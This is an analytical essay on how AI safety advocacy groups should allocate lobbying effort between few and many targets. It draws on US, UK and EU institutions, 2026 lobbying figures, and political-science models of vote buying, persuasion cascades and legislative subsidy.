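# Concentrated versus dispersed advocacy targets for AI safety policy

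## Who decides AI policy, and what does it mean to concentrate advocacy?

In AI safety advocacy, groups outside government try to win rules for the most capable AI systems, such as mandatory testing, incident reporting or limits on the pace of development. Most of these groups are small, and staff time is their main expense. Thousands of people could act on their requests, including members of national and state legislatures, ministers, governors and agency officials. A group therefore has to choose its targets, meaning the people or bodies whose decisions it tries to change.

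Suppose a group's three lobbyists can hold 150 serious meetings in a legislative session. They can brief 150 legislators once each, or five legislators thirty times each. Advocacy is dispersed when a group spreads a fixed budget over many targets, and concentrated when it spends most of that budget on a few. One briefing may be enough to alert a legislator who has never thought about AI safety. Producing a bill may take thirty, since someone has to help draft it, find cosponsors and answer industry's objections as they arise.

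Most real campaigns fall somewhere between these plans, and counting contacts doesn't show where. A better measure is the effective number of targets, N = 1/Σs_i², where s_i is the share of the budget that goes to target i. Political scientists use the same formula to count the parties in a parliament. N is 150 for 150 equal briefings and 5 for five equal targets. If a group splits 60% of its time equally among three committee chairs and the other 40% equally among 97 other members, it has contacted 100 people, but its N is only about 8, so its campaign is concentrated.

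### People, institutions and jurisdictions

Advocacy can be concentrated on a few people within an institution, a few institutions, or a few jurisdictions. A campaign can be narrow in one of these respects and broad in another, though advocates often argue about them as if they were one choice. ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns to prevent superintelligence (AI far more capable than people), began in the United Kingdom with cold outreach to every lawmaker, so its campaign was dispersed within one parliament but concentrated entirely on one country.

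The chipmaker Nvidia took a narrow approach in its effort to sell advanced chips to China. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, cultivated a close relationship with President Trump and lobbied for months before the administration agreed, in December 2025, to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. OpenAI's lobbying in the third quarter of 2026 stayed in one jurisdiction but covered many institutions: Congress, the White House, the Commerce and State Departments and the Small Business Administration, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Encode AI, a safety group with a small staff, has people in Washington and in two state capitals, Sacramento and Boston.

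The effort required to add a target also varies. Lobbying one more legislator in the same building takes one more meeting. Adding a venue, meaning an institution that can make or block a policy, takes a different skill, because commenting on an agency's proposed rule is very different from drafting a floor amendment. Expanding to a new country requires staff who know its law and its parties. Formal entry is the easy part. ControlAI joined the German lobby register in January 2026, and its entry with the Bundestag (2026) lists zero euros of lobbying expenditure and no lobbying staff for its 2025 financial year.

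### Who can make or stop AI rules

| Decision-maker | What it can make happen | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| **US federal** | | |
| Committee chairs | Hearings, a committee vote on a bill | A bill, by leaving it off the agenda |
| House Speaker, Senate majority leader | A floor vote | A bill, by giving it no floor time |
| Any 41 senators | Nothing alone | Most bills, since ending debate takes 60 votes |
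| President | Executive orders, signature of bills | A bill, unless two-thirds of each chamber override the veto |
| Agencies | Rules and enforcement under existing statutes | Action, by delay |
| **US states** | | |
| Legislatures | State laws | State bills |
| Governors | Signature of bills, state executive orders | State bills, by veto |
| **United Kingdom** | | |
| Government ministers | Government bills, regulations | Other members' bills, by withholding time |
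| Backbench MPs | Amendments, debates, private members' bills | A government bill, if enough of the governing party rebel |
| House of Lords | Amendments, debates | Little for good; it can delay most bills by about a year |
| **European Union** | | |
| Commission | Proposals for law; enforcement through its AI Office | A law, by not proposing it |
| Parliament | Amendments and, with the Council, adoption | A proposal |
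| Council (national ministers) | Amendments and, with Parliament, adoption | A proposal |

A veto point is a stage at which one person or body can stop a proposal. The US federal system has many, and a bill has to pass all of them. In September 2026, a researcher had just resigned from Anthropic with a warning about extinction, and the heads of several AI companies had called for a slower pace. House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to keep the chamber in session until it passed AI safeguards. Johnson appeared to rule it out, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Washington scrambles to meet calls for AI guardrails*. But the person with the formal power to block a bill may not be the one deciding its fate. Johnson was largely deferring to the White House, according to an Associated Press report in Mediafax's *Liderii din domeniul tehnologiei solicită reglementarea inteligenței artificiale*,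 so an advocate who spent a month lobbying the Speaker's staff might have done better to lobby the White House.

Members of Congress introduce many more AI bills than Congress enacts. Project On Government Oversight's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026) cites a count of at least 99 AI bills in the 2025–2026 Congress. Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026), a law firm's selective list, showed only one enacted by August 3, 2026, the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish sexual images of people without their consent. Lobbyists interviewed for Bloomberg Government's *Trump AI Framework Will Supercharge Work—for Lobbyists* (2026) expected little to pass that year, for reasons including scarce floor time and disagreement over preemption (a federal measure overriding state law).

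Agencies can act without a new vote. In November 2026, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule targeting a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. Agencies can also fail to act when told to. As part of the contest over state AI laws, a presidential order of December 2025 gave the Federal Trade Commission and the Commerce Department tasks due by March 11. Six weeks after that deadline, Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) found three of the required steps still missing.

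In the United Kingdom, a government with a Commons majority controls most of the timetable, so ministers largely decide whether an AI bill exists. Backbenchers and peers have weaker tools. ControlAI advised on a 2026 amendment that would let ministers order data centres to shut down in an AI emergency. More than ten of the 650 MPs support it, which is too few to pass it but can oblige a minister to answer. In the European Union, the Commission proposes laws, and Parliament and the Council must both agree to them. Because the AI Act is already law, much of what is still undecided about the most capable models is up to officials at the AI Office, who supervise the developers of general-purpose systems.

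### Access and influence

Access means getting a meeting or a hearing, while influence is the difference advocacy makes to a decision compared with what would have happened without it. Access became much easier to get in the autumn of 2026. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, the blogger thezvi quotes a magazine account of a Washington meeting that Nate Soares, a prominent advocate of halting the development of superintelligence, had planned with one representative. About six members came through the room, asking how much time was left and what they should do. By a count of meetings, this was six times as successful as planned, but it is much harder to establish whether it changed a single vote or clause.

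On a policy scale from 0 (no rules) to 10 (a ban on the most advanced systems), let p be the policy a group wants, o₁ the actual outcome, and o₀ the outcome without the group's advocacy. The group's influence is |p − o₀| − |p − o₁|, which is how much closer its advocacy moved the outcome to p. Suppose the group wants 8 and the law ends up at 5. Its influence is 3 if the law would otherwise have been at 2, and zero if the law would have been at 5 anyway. Nobody can observe o₀, and researchers usually deal with this in one of three ways.

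One method is process tracing, which reconstructs a decision step by step from drafts, diaries and interviews to find the point where contact with an advocate preceded a change. The H200 decision looks like persuasive evidence of influence, because months of lobbying and a personal tie preceded the permission. But the decisive conversations were private, and no document can show whether Trump would have allowed the sales anyway. The method is also slow, so researchers can apply it to only a handful of cases, and they tend to pick dramatic ones.

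Researchers can also ask the people involved in a decision whose influence mattered. This is quick and can reveal what happened in private, but the answers may be biased, because advocates want to impress donors and officials want to appear independent of lobbyists. ControlAI writes that its coalition of lawmakers has led to two parliamentary debates. This may well be true, but ControlAI has the most to gain from the claim. Much of the evidence about safety groups comes from the groups themselves.

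The remaining method is to record what each organisation asked for and score how close the outcome came, which researchers can do for hundreds of issues. Because the score measures only that distance, |p − o₁|, researchers cannot use it to separate influence from luck. On September 16, 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI 2026) joined a long list of organisations in a letter asking the Senate for binding federal standards that would leave states free to go further. In November, Politico reported that Representative Lori Trahan was rewriting the FRONTIER Act, a House bill on advanced AI, so that it would override only state laws weaker than its own terms. If the new text became law, the signatories would score well on that point. But there had been an election since the letter, and Trahan may have wanted the change all along. The method can also give a group a low score when it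 has quietly prevented a worse outcome.

### The resources on each side

In the third quarter of 2026, Nvidia reported spending $2.15 million on federal lobbying, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, a record for each. Their filings total $5.79 million, but the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog, puts the total at about $7.5 million. Infobae attributes the gap to accounting, since Nvidia files under a tax-code definition of lobbying and the other two under the definition in lobbying law. By the watchdog's count, the total rose 23% from the previous quarter and 61% from a year earlier.

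Older technology companies still spend more. Meta alone reported $5.9 million for the quarter (Gold, 2026, *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*), slightly more than those three filings combined. Fortune (2026) counted 307 lobbyists working for Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI in the first quarter, more than one for every two members of Congress. Across all clients, Washington lobbyists took in almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*.

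These sums overstate the money spent opposing safety rules. Nvidia's filing also covers 6G networks and quantum computing, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia set US lobbying spending records* (2026). Some of the companies also favour more oversight than others. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) cautions that a declared expense does not show that any decision changed. But the figures leave out election spending through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited sums on campaigns.

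Safety groups publish less about their finances, so staff numbers have to serve as a rough guide. ControlAI's report on 2025 puts its whole team at fewer than 15 people. About three of them were briefing UK politicians full time, according to *How effective is ControlAI's parliamentary outreach*. According to *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI*, the group had roughly one person working in the United States during five months in which it met 18 members of Congress and more than 90 congressional offices. The $50 million in that title appears to be a plan, not a current budget. Encode AI's website lists at least eight staff. A summary posted under *One year of PauseAI UK* puts that protest group's costs at around £100,000 a year, roughly what Anthropic spends on federal lobbying in a week.

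Lobbying costs less in state capitals than in Washington. Two safety organisations spent nearly $50,000, not counting staff time, on lobbying for an AI bill in Nebraska between January and mid-March 2026. The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* called that considerable for a state-level effort. Nvidia spent about as much on federal lobbying every two days in the third quarter.

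### Where things stand in December 2026

Republicans hold both chambers of Congress until January 2027, and the annual defence bill is the last large bill still moving to which other measures can be attached. Johnson and the Democratic leader in the House, Hakeem Jeffries, both support adding restrictions on chip exports to it. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won both chambers in the November elections, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Jeffries is set to become Speaker, and Senate Democrats re-elected Chuck Schumer as their leader on December 1.

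The change of majority gives Democrats every committee chair and control of the floor schedule, but it doesn't remove the other federal veto points. An AI bill backed by all 56 Democratic senators still needs four Republican votes to end debate. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks those votes are within reach, since Republicans such as Josh Hawley and John Kennedy have pressed for action themselves. Overriding a veto by Trump, who opposes binding rules, takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, including 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 30 in the House. Wiblin doubts that a strong bill could win that many votes at present levels of concern. He points instead to measures already popular in both parties, provisions attached to bills the president would find very hard to veto, Senate confirmations, and hearings at which company staff testify under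 oath.

In *On exporting agency to Washington, DC*, ethanelasky (2026) lists seven proposals already in circulation, from an incident-reporting bill to a ban on superintelligence, and argues that their final wording is still open because few voters or party leaders have fixed positions on them. Trahan may go ahead with her version of the FRONTIER Act without her Republican co-author. A new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in the House has more than two dozen members from both parties, though a caucus cannot send a bill to the floor. Outside Washington, Democrats will hold 30 governorships and have taken full control of six more state governments.

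It is still unclear which members of Congress will matter most. In October Jeffries declined to rule out a select panel on AI, and some incoming committee leaders have since lobbied against one to protect their jurisdiction. Schumer has not said whether he wants a joint committee of the two chambers. Until the leaders decide, a group that wants to concentrate on the chairs with power over an AI bill has to guess who those chairs will be.

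## When do a few decision-makers settle the outcome, and when are many needed?

A group that has to guess who will chair the important committees can focus on two or three likely people or divide its time among everyone who might get a post. The better choice depends partly on whether a single meeting with a legislator achieves most of what the group could hope for, or whether she needs weeks of help before she acts.

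### How support grows with time

A response curve gives the chance that a member becomes a supporter after a certain amount of attention. In an illustrative case, a group has 60 staff-days to spend, and a member's chance after d days is 1 − e^(−d/10). The early days raise the chance most, so five days give a 39% chance and twenty days give only 86%. Spending five days on each of twelve members produces about 4.7 supporters on average, while spending twenty days on each of three members produces about 2.6. Spending one day on each of sixty members would produce even more, about 5.7.

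In practice, a lobbyist has to learn something about each member before the first useful conversation, and this limits how many members are worth lobbying. If preparation takes two of the days spent on each member, the best plan is to spend seven and a half days on each of eight members, which wins 3.4 supporters. With the same preparation time, spending five days on each of twelve members wins 3.1.

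Other work has no effect until a group does enough of it. A bill must be complete before a legislator can introduce it, so a group offering legislative subsidy (research, drafting and vote counts for a legislator who already agrees) may need to spend weeks with one office before it gets any result. Suppose a member has no chance of becoming an active supporter if the group spends less than 15 days on them, and a 0.7 chance if it spends 15 or more. A group with 60 days would expect 2.8 active supporters if it split them among four members, but none if it split them among twelve.

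Averages can mislead when a vote depends on winning over a fixed number of people. If an AI bill is four Republican senators short of ending debate, winning over three is no better than winning over none. The table is based on the assumption that at least twelve Republicans are equally open to persuasion and decide independently.

| Plan for 60 days | Average supporters, smooth curve | Chance of four or more | Average supporters, 15-day threshold | Chance of four or more |
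|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 senators, 20 days each | 2.6 | 0% | 2.1 | 0% |
| 4 senators, 15 days each | 3.1 | 36% | 2.8 | 24% |
| 6 senators, 10 days each | 3.8 | 61% | 0 | 0% |
| 12 senators, 5 days each | 4.7 | 76% | 0 | 0% |

On the smooth curve, approaching twelve senators instead of four doubles the chance of success, mainly because the group can succeed despite some refusals. With the threshold, only spending 15 days on each of four senators has any chance of working. A group can get a rough idea of which curve it faces by recording what senators do after one meeting, after three and after ten. However, these estimates assume that senators decide independently, which makes the twelve-senator plan look better than it is. Senators from one party watch each other, and approaching more of them helps little if they all refuse for the same reason.

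### Which members are pivotal

Some members' support matters more because they are more likely to be pivotal, meaning that their switch would change the outcome. A better measure of a plan is therefore Σ w_i p_i, where p_i is the chance of winning over member i and w_i is the chance that she is pivotal. On the smooth curve, a group does best when one more day would add the same amount to this sum whichever member it was spent on. This means spending 10 × ln(w_i/w_j) more days on member i than on member j.

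Suppose a committee chair is ten times as likely to be pivotal as each of eleven colleagues. She should get about 26 days of advocacy and each colleague about three, a lead of 23 days. The effective number of targets falls from 12 to about 4.6, so a large enough difference in power justifies a fairly concentrated campaign even when the first days spent on each person count most. If she has only an even chance of becoming chair, her weight relative to each colleague drops from 10 to 5.5 and her lead drops to 17 days.

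An ordinary member's influence depends on how close the vote is. If a bill needs 60 votes in a chamber of 100, and each of the other 99 members independently has a 60% chance of voting yes, a given member's vote decides the outcome about 8% of the time. This falls to 1.3% if the others' chance is 50%, and to roughly one in 27,000 if it is 40%. Winning over one more member is worth almost nothing when a bill is far behind, so an advocacy group has to bring over many at once or choose a more modest bill. A chair also has less influence in this case, because scheduling a hopeless bill changes very little.

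A small group that meets whoever agrees to see it may have many meetings but few with people who can settle the outcome. The political scientist Amy McKay argues in *Stealth Lobbying* (reviewed by the Independent Institute) that lobbyists give the most attention to the least informed and least influential legislators.

### When an opponent can lobby last

An advocate who wins a majority can lose it if industry lobbyists later approach the same legislators. *Buying Supermajorities* (Groseclose and Snyder, 1996) models this problem as two rivals who pay legislators for votes, one after the other. It shows that buying a larger coalition than necessary can be cheaper if the losing side always gets a last chance to attack it. Earlier theorists had mostly expected the winner to buy the smallest coalition that could win, because extra votes cost money.

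Suppose a bill needs 60 of 100 votes, the members are indifferent to it, and an opponent will spend up to W to defeat it. The sponsor goes first and pays k members an amount a each. If a member who receives two equal offers takes the later one, the opponent can win over a paid member by matching a. The opponent must leave the bill with only 59 votes, so it must win over k − 59 members at a total cost of (k − 59)a. The sponsor is safe if that cost is at least W, which requires paying each member at least W/(k − 59), or kW/(k − 59) in total.

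Holding exactly 60 members costs 60W. Losing any one of them would defeat the bill, so each must get W, the amount the opponent would spend on the whole fight. The total falls to 6.4W with 70 members, 3.8W with 80, and 2.4W with all 100. Most of the saving comes from the first few extra members.

The example assumes that both sides know each other's budgets, that members keep their bargains, and that the opponent moves last. It also assumes that members are indifferent to the bill, which is the least realistic assumption. If a member dislikes the bill, the sponsor has to compensate her for that as well as protect her vote from the opponent. Going from 80 members to 100 saves about 1.4W, or 0.07W for each extra member, so the sponsor should stop at 80 if overcoming the extra members' dislike would cost more than that on average. Some members may oppose the bill at any price. If 30 do, the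 sponsor can hold at most 70 votes and pays 6.4W, and if 40 do, it is back to paying 60W. If 60 members support the bill so strongly that the opponent couldn't afford to move even one, the sponsor doesn't need anyone else.

Banks (2000), in *Buying Supermajorities in Finite Legislatures*, found an error in Groseclose and Snyder's condition for when the smallest winning coalition would form. In their reply, *Vote Buying, Supermajorities, and Flooded Coalitions* (2000), Groseclose and Snyder accepted the correction and restored the result by assuming that the winner doesn't pay every member of its coalition. Their argument for oversized coalitions still holds, but the new assumption excludes cases like the example above, where everyone receives an equal payment.

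The payments in the example need not be taken literally. Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2002) argue that campaign contributions are a form of political participation and consumption, not a way to buy policy. A safety group is more likely to "pay" with staff time, expert help or public credit, and the opponent's offer may be a warning about jobs in the district. The lesson about spare votes still applies. So does the imbalance in spending, since even the cheapest coalition in the example costs more than twice what the opponent is willing to spend. A group with a dozen staff can't outmatch a determined industry by that margin. It has a better chance with members who already hold firm views, or with provisions that industry doesn't much mind.

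### Persuading members through their colleagues

A group with little time can also let some legislators persuade others. In *Consensus Building*, Caillaud and Tirole (2007) asked how a sponsor should persuade a committee whose members have to spend time and effort to understand the proposal. Each member is unsure whether the proposal would help or hurt her. She can accept or reject it unread, or study the sponsor's evidence and find out.

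Suppose a helpful proposal is worth 1 to her, a harmful one costs her 1, and studying the evidence costs 0.2. The working-paper version, *Consensus building* (2007), sorts members by the chance they give the proposal of helping them:

- below 20%, a hard-core opponent, who rejects it and won't read the evidence;
- from 20% to 50%, a mellow opponent, who rejects it unread but will study the evidence if the sponsor brings it to her;
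- from 50% to 80%, a moderate ally, who accepts it unread but would look at the evidence if she had it;
- above 80%, a champion, who accepts it and doesn't bother to read.

In a hypothetical committee of two, both members must approve a proposal for it to pass. A moderate ally sees a 60% chance that it benefits her, a mellow opponent sees a 40% chance, and anything good for the opponent is also good for the ally. If the sponsor briefs only the opponent, she approves 40% of the time and the ally goes along. If the sponsor briefs only the ally, she approves 60% of the time, and her approval raises the opponent's estimate from 40% to 67%, which is enough for the opponent to accept the proposal without reading it. Caillaud and Tirole call this a persuasion cascade. Briefing the ally instead of the opponent therefore raises the proposal's chance of passing from 40% to 60%.

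If a champion at 85% replaces the ally, the chance of success falls from 60% to 40%, even though she is a keener supporter. She will not study the evidence, so her colleague learns nothing new from her support, and the sponsor has to go back to briefing the opponent. AI safety groups could have the same problem if they rely on a few devoted legislators, because colleagues who know that a legislator backs every restriction on AI learn little when she backs one more.

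In larger committees, the best person to brief may be someone between the keenest member and the one whose vote is hardest to get. Suppose four members must all agree, and they put the chance that a proposal is good for them at 90%, 70%, 50% and 40%. Suppose also that whatever is good for a more sceptical member is good for the less sceptical ones. The sponsor should brief the 70% member, because her approval after study raises the 40% member's estimate to 57%, and the other members then agree too. *Consensus building* calls her the "informational pivot", as distinct from the voting pivot, the member whose vote completes the required number.

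Cascades work only among members whose interests overlap. If members can't infer their own benefit from another member's, the sponsor has to convince each sceptic separately. If their interests conflict, one member's approval gives another a reason to object, as when a Republican distrusts a bill because a Democrat has studied it and likes it. Caillaud and Tirole also left open what happens when an opponent starts its own cascade, which technology companies would certainly try to do.

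Congressional whips, the party officials who count and gather votes, work in much the same way. In *Does Money Buy Power?* (Leech, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2007), a House Democratic leadership aide describes a whip operation on permanent normal trade relations with China. Members met to hear an outside expert, and each left with five or six colleagues to talk to. They reported back on what each undecided colleague wanted, and the whips tried to provide it. Ten members can reach 50 or 60 others this way, and a group outside Congress might need to brief only the ten. The whips still lost, because the other side had the support of the White House, three former presidents and much of American business.

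With network models, one can choose an intermediary more exactly. Suppose that when a member changes her position, each colleague who listens to her moves one-fifth as far. A member with ten listeners is then worth 1 + 10 × 0.2 = 3 times as much as a member with none, and on the smooth curve above she should get 11 more days. The economists Groll and Prummer, and separately Battaglini and Patacchini, have studied lobbying in such networks of legislators. In Battaglini and Patacchini's model, interest groups generally give more money to members with more influence over their colleagues.

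Strong ties among decision-makers don't always help a lobbyist. *Navigating the Lobbying Landscape* (Giachini, Ciambezi and colleagues, 2025) simulated lobbying in a network of agents who influence one another. Lobbyists could win over the whole network in some conditions, but in others peer pressure split it into opposing camps. These results come from simulations, and a small advocacy group in Washington would also struggle to find out who listens to whom. Past co-sponsorship offers a clue, but a legislator may co-sponsor a colleague's bill as a favour without trusting her judgement on AI.

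### Blocking a bill and passing one

Opponents can stop a bill by winning at any one veto point, so its supporters have to win at all of them. If a bill must pass six stages and has an independent 70% chance at each, its chance of becoming law is 12%. Supporters who raise the chance at one stage to 90% bring the total to only 15%, but opponents who cut it at one stage to 10% bring the total below 2%. To have an even chance of becoming law, the bill would need about an 89% chance at every stage.

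Opponents can therefore spend their whole budget on one chair or a handful of senators at the stage where the bill is most vulnerable. In the supermajority model, they can also wait to see where the sponsor's coalition is thinnest. Supporters can rarely concentrate this way, because a chair who schedules their bill gets it past only one stage.

A vote count that one lobbyist gave to Leech and colleagues shows how many more members a group may need to win over to pass a bill than to block one. Before its campaign, the lobbyist's organisation had counted 131 House members solidly for its policy, 223 solidly against and 81 mixed. To pass a bill with all 435 members voting, it needed 218 votes, which meant winning every mixed member and six firm opponents. To sustain a presidential veto of a bill it disliked, it needed 146 votes, which meant winning only 15 of the mixed members. A group in that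 position could plausibly block a bill, but not pass one, by working closely with 20 or 30 people.

A bill can fail even when almost nobody opposes it. In 1999, telephone companies and trade associations began campaigning to repeal a 3% federal tax on phone bills, introduced in 1898 to help pay for the Spanish-American War. They recruited nearly 100 groups, including consumer organisations, and faced no organised opposition. The House passed the repeal in May 2000 with only two members against, but Senate leaders had other priorities and postponed it. In October, Congress included the repeal in a spending bill, which the president vetoed for unrelated reasons. By the next Congress, the budget surplus that had justified a tax cut was gone. Court rulings gave the companies part of what they wanted six years later.

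The advantage shifts to a provision's supporters when it is already in a bill that Congress is almost certain to pass. Opponents then need a majority to remove it, as they did when the Senate voted 99–1 in July 2025 to strike a moratorium on state AI laws. This is one reason advocates care so much about the annual defence bill. Where one decision-maker can settle the matter, as with Nvidia's H200 sales or a British government bill, persuading a few people may be enough to get a policy adopted as well as to block it.

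Safety groups have to build support at every stage in Congress to pass mandatory testing, but they need only 41 of the new Senate's 56 Democrats to block preemption. In the preemption fight, they could concentrate on keeping the support of Democrats who might waver.

### The evidence from 98 lobbying issues

In *Lobbying and Policy Change*, Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) checked some of this reasoning against a broad sample of real campaigns, following 98 issues in Washington for about four years each. Earlier research had often dealt with famous fights or bills that reached a final vote, which made lobbying look more dramatic than it usually is. To avoid this, they drew organisations at random from lobbying disclosure reports, giving more weight to the most active ones, and asked a lobbyist at each to name the most recent federal issue he or she had worked on.

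The issues included both national controversies and obscure matters such as how Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people, pays for screening tests. The researchers then conducted more than 300 interviews between 1999 and 2002. They grouped everyone who wanted the same outcome into a "side", whether or not those people worked together, and found 214 sides and 2,221 advocates. About 40% of the advocates were government officials. Few officials were neutral, so the simple picture of a lobbyist persuading an undecided legislator seems rather misleading.

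Policy had not changed on almost seven in ten issues by the end of the first two-year Congress, and on six in ten after four years. Sides defending existing policy won more often, although the challengers outnumbered them and were more likely to use several common tactics, such as meeting legislators and mobilising their members. Where policy had changed after four years, significant changes were more than twice as common as modest ones. Lobbying had gone on for at least six years on 62 of the 98 issues, so a safety group that spends everything on one promising session is taking a considerable risk.

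Money did little to explain who won. Leech and colleagues counted how often the side with more of a given resource got what it wanted on an issue. Across eight measures, including lobbying expenditure, campaign contributions and membership, that side won 45% to 56% of the time, and none of these figures differed significantly from an even split. According to Chicago Reference's description of the book, resources explain less than 5% of the difference between success and failure.

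Some allies inside government mattered slightly more. Baumgartner and colleagues counted how many officials were actively campaigning for each side. Sides with more committee leaders and senior department officials tended to do better, with correlations between 0.10 and 0.18 on four measures of success. Support from party leaders or the White House was not significantly related to success. This is weak evidence for concentrating on committee chairs, because a correlation of 0.18 accounts for only about 3% of the variation in outcomes, and chairs may prefer to join campaigns that are already likely to win.

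A group could still lose by spending less, even though the link between money and success is weak. Well-funded campaigns tend to attract well-funded opponents. The correlation between the two sides' resources was 0.44 on issues where policy stayed the same and 0.40 on issues where it changed. If the two sides match each other's spending, their efforts can cancel out, even though either side would lose by stopping. Challengers had a large advantage in resources on at least twelve issues, and policy changed on five of them, about the same rate as in the whole sample. That comparison is more informative than the overall correlations, but twelve cases are too few for a firm conclusion.

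There are other reasons for caution. The Sunlight Foundation's *How the Lobbying Top Tier explains an influence paradox* (2014) points out that spending can cancel out across all groups while a few at the top still get much of what they want. Baumgartner and colleagues acknowledge that existing policy may also reflect wealthy groups' victories in earlier decades, and their sample leaves out issues that nobody managed to raise. *How Lobbying Matters* (2025), an *Annual Review of Political Science* survey of newer research, finds that lobbyists do affect policy by trading money for access and influence, giving officials information that changes their positions, and mobilising citizens or coalitions.

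Baumgartner and colleagues also collected their cases more than two decades ago, mostly from lobbyists whose work involved Congress. They warn that their method may undercount disputes handled entirely by agencies or courts. Their figures are therefore a better guide to the prospects of an AI bill in Congress than to those of a technical rule at the Commerce Department, where fewer people have to agree.

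## Should advocates approach allies, undecided members or opponents?

Lobbyists spend much of their time with legislators who already agree with them. In a study of American trade policy, Bauer, Pool and Dexter (1963) found that lobbyists gave most attention to their strong supporters. The lobbyists seemed to work as a "service bureau" for friendly offices, and the researchers concluded that stories of lobbyists' power to persuade Congress were mostly propaganda. Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, argue that this service is how lobbyists get results. Other political scientists expect lobbying to achieve more with members who might change sides.

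A safety group with three lobbyists has to choose between allies and undecided members. It can spend January helping a Democrat who already wants mandatory testing or meeting Republican senators who have never taken a position on AI.

### Members who might change sides

In *Counteractive Lobbying*, Austen-Smith and Wright (1994) treat lobbying as persuasion. A group knows something a legislator doesn't, such as how a bill would work or what her voters think of it, and tells her in the hope of changing her position. It has no reason to visit members whose positions are very unlikely to change, even its closest allies. It should spend most time on undecided members, but also visit its weaker allies to counter the other side's attempts to win them over.

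If a briefing multiplies the odds that a senator supports a bill by 1.5, an undecided senator's chance of support rises from 50% to 60%, but a firm ally's rises only from 90% to 93% and a firm opponent's from 10% to 14%. If industry lobbyists lower a weak ally's chance from 70% to 61% and a visit from the advocacy group brings it back to 70%, the visit has added nine percentage points, although anyone comparing her position before and after the campaign would see no change.

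On this theory, a small group should run a moderately concentrated campaign. It should skip members whose minds are made up and divide its time among those who are undecided or nearly so, returning to wavering allies whenever the other side has lobbied them.

Hall and Deardorff object that lobbyists don't behave this way. Most research finds that they concentrate on allies, including strong ones, avoid enemies, and don't often approach undecided members. Hall and Deardorff also doubt that a lobbyist's information often decides a vote, since an undecided member already hears from party whips, colleagues, White House staff and her constituents. And a legislator who only has to choose between yes and no hardly needs the long reports and policy analyses that lobbyists bring her.

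### Allies on the committee first

Hojnacki and Kimball (1998), in *Organized Interests and the Decision of Whom to Lobby in Congress*, paired organisations with individual House committee members and examined what led an organisation to lobby a given member. Organisations gave the highest priority to their allies on the committee, who can shape a bill's text before the rest of the chamber sees it and lobby other members on the organisation's behalf. Organisations with a strong resource base also lobbied undecided members and opponents.

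A small safety group would therefore start with friendly members of the committee considering its bill and might never reach anyone else, whereas Nvidia or Meta can afford to meet with everyone.

These findings describe what groups do, which may differ from what works. Lobbyists may favour friendly offices simply because those offices answer their emails. Hall and Deardorff think this unlikely, since lobbyists are experienced specialists who are paid well to win. But clients can rarely observe influence, so a lobbyist can keep a client happy for years by reporting many friendly meetings, whether or not they influenced anyone.

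### How a subsidy works

Hall and Deardorff start from the premise that a legislator and her staff have limited time and care about several issues at once, some much more than others. To have much effect on a bill, she has to write proposals, negotiate compromises, recruit colleagues or obstruct the other side, all of which take more work than voting. A lobbyist works on very few issues and knows them far better than she does.

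An ally may do little for a cause because her office has no time for it. A lobbyist can help by supplying research, draft text, and political intelligence such as vote counts, procedural advice and warnings about how others will react. In economic terms, this expands the legislator's time budget without changing her preferences.

How much a group's help increases the AI work done in a legislator's office depends on how much she already cares about the issue. Suppose two legislators each have 100 staff-hours a month. A lukewarm supporter gives 10 of them to AI, and a keen supporter gives 60. A group then does 10 hours of AI work for each, and both legislators keep dividing their total, now 110 hours, in the same proportions. The lukewarm supporter wants 11 hours of AI work, one more than before. The group has already done 10, so her staff do one and move the other nine to different issues.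 The keen supporter wants 66 hours, six more than before.

Hall and Deardorff think most lobbying is closer to a matching grant, where the help is useful only if the office puts in work of its own. A lobbyist can suggest a good amendment, but only the member can offer it, and one of her aides has to set aside other work to finish the text and look for support. Suppose a group promises an hour of work for every hour that an office spends on AI. A legislator who was giving AI 20 of her 100 hours now gets two hours for each one she spends. If this persuades her to raise her own share to 30, the issue gets 60 hours in all and her other causes fall from 80 to 70, even though her views haven't changed.

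None of this works on opponents. A group can't reduce their staff hours, and they have no use for research supporting a bill they want to defeat. An undecided member probably won't use the material either. Private vote counts are an exception because they are as useful to an opponent as to an ally. A group can safely publish its research, but it should share its list of wavering senators only with people it trusts.

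This kind of help also avoids a problem with buying votes, where either side can break the bargain. The legislator is pursuing her own goals, so no bargain is needed. The lobbyist also has little reason to mislead her, because bad information would damage a cause they share.

The three accounts recommend quite different visits:

| Legislator | Austen-Smith and Wright | Hojnacki and Kimball | Hall and Deardorff |
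|---|---|---|---|
| Strong ally | Hardly any | First, if on the committee | Most |
| Weak ally | Some, to answer the other side | First, if on the committee | Less than strong allies |
| Undecided | Most | If resources allow | Seldom, mainly before a close public vote |
| Weak opponent | At least as much as weak allies | If resources allow | Seldom, mainly before a close public vote |
| Firm opponent | Hardly any | If resources allow | None |

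### Which allies, and how many

An ally's effectiveness matters as well as their conviction. Hall and Deardorff expect lobbyists to prefer legislators whose work achieves more, such as committee leaders and leaders of the majority party. Committee leaders also have more professional staff. If ten donated hours would add six hours of work on AI in a new member's office and only three in a committee chair's, but each hour in the chair's office moved a bill three times as far, the donation would achieve 50% more with the chair.

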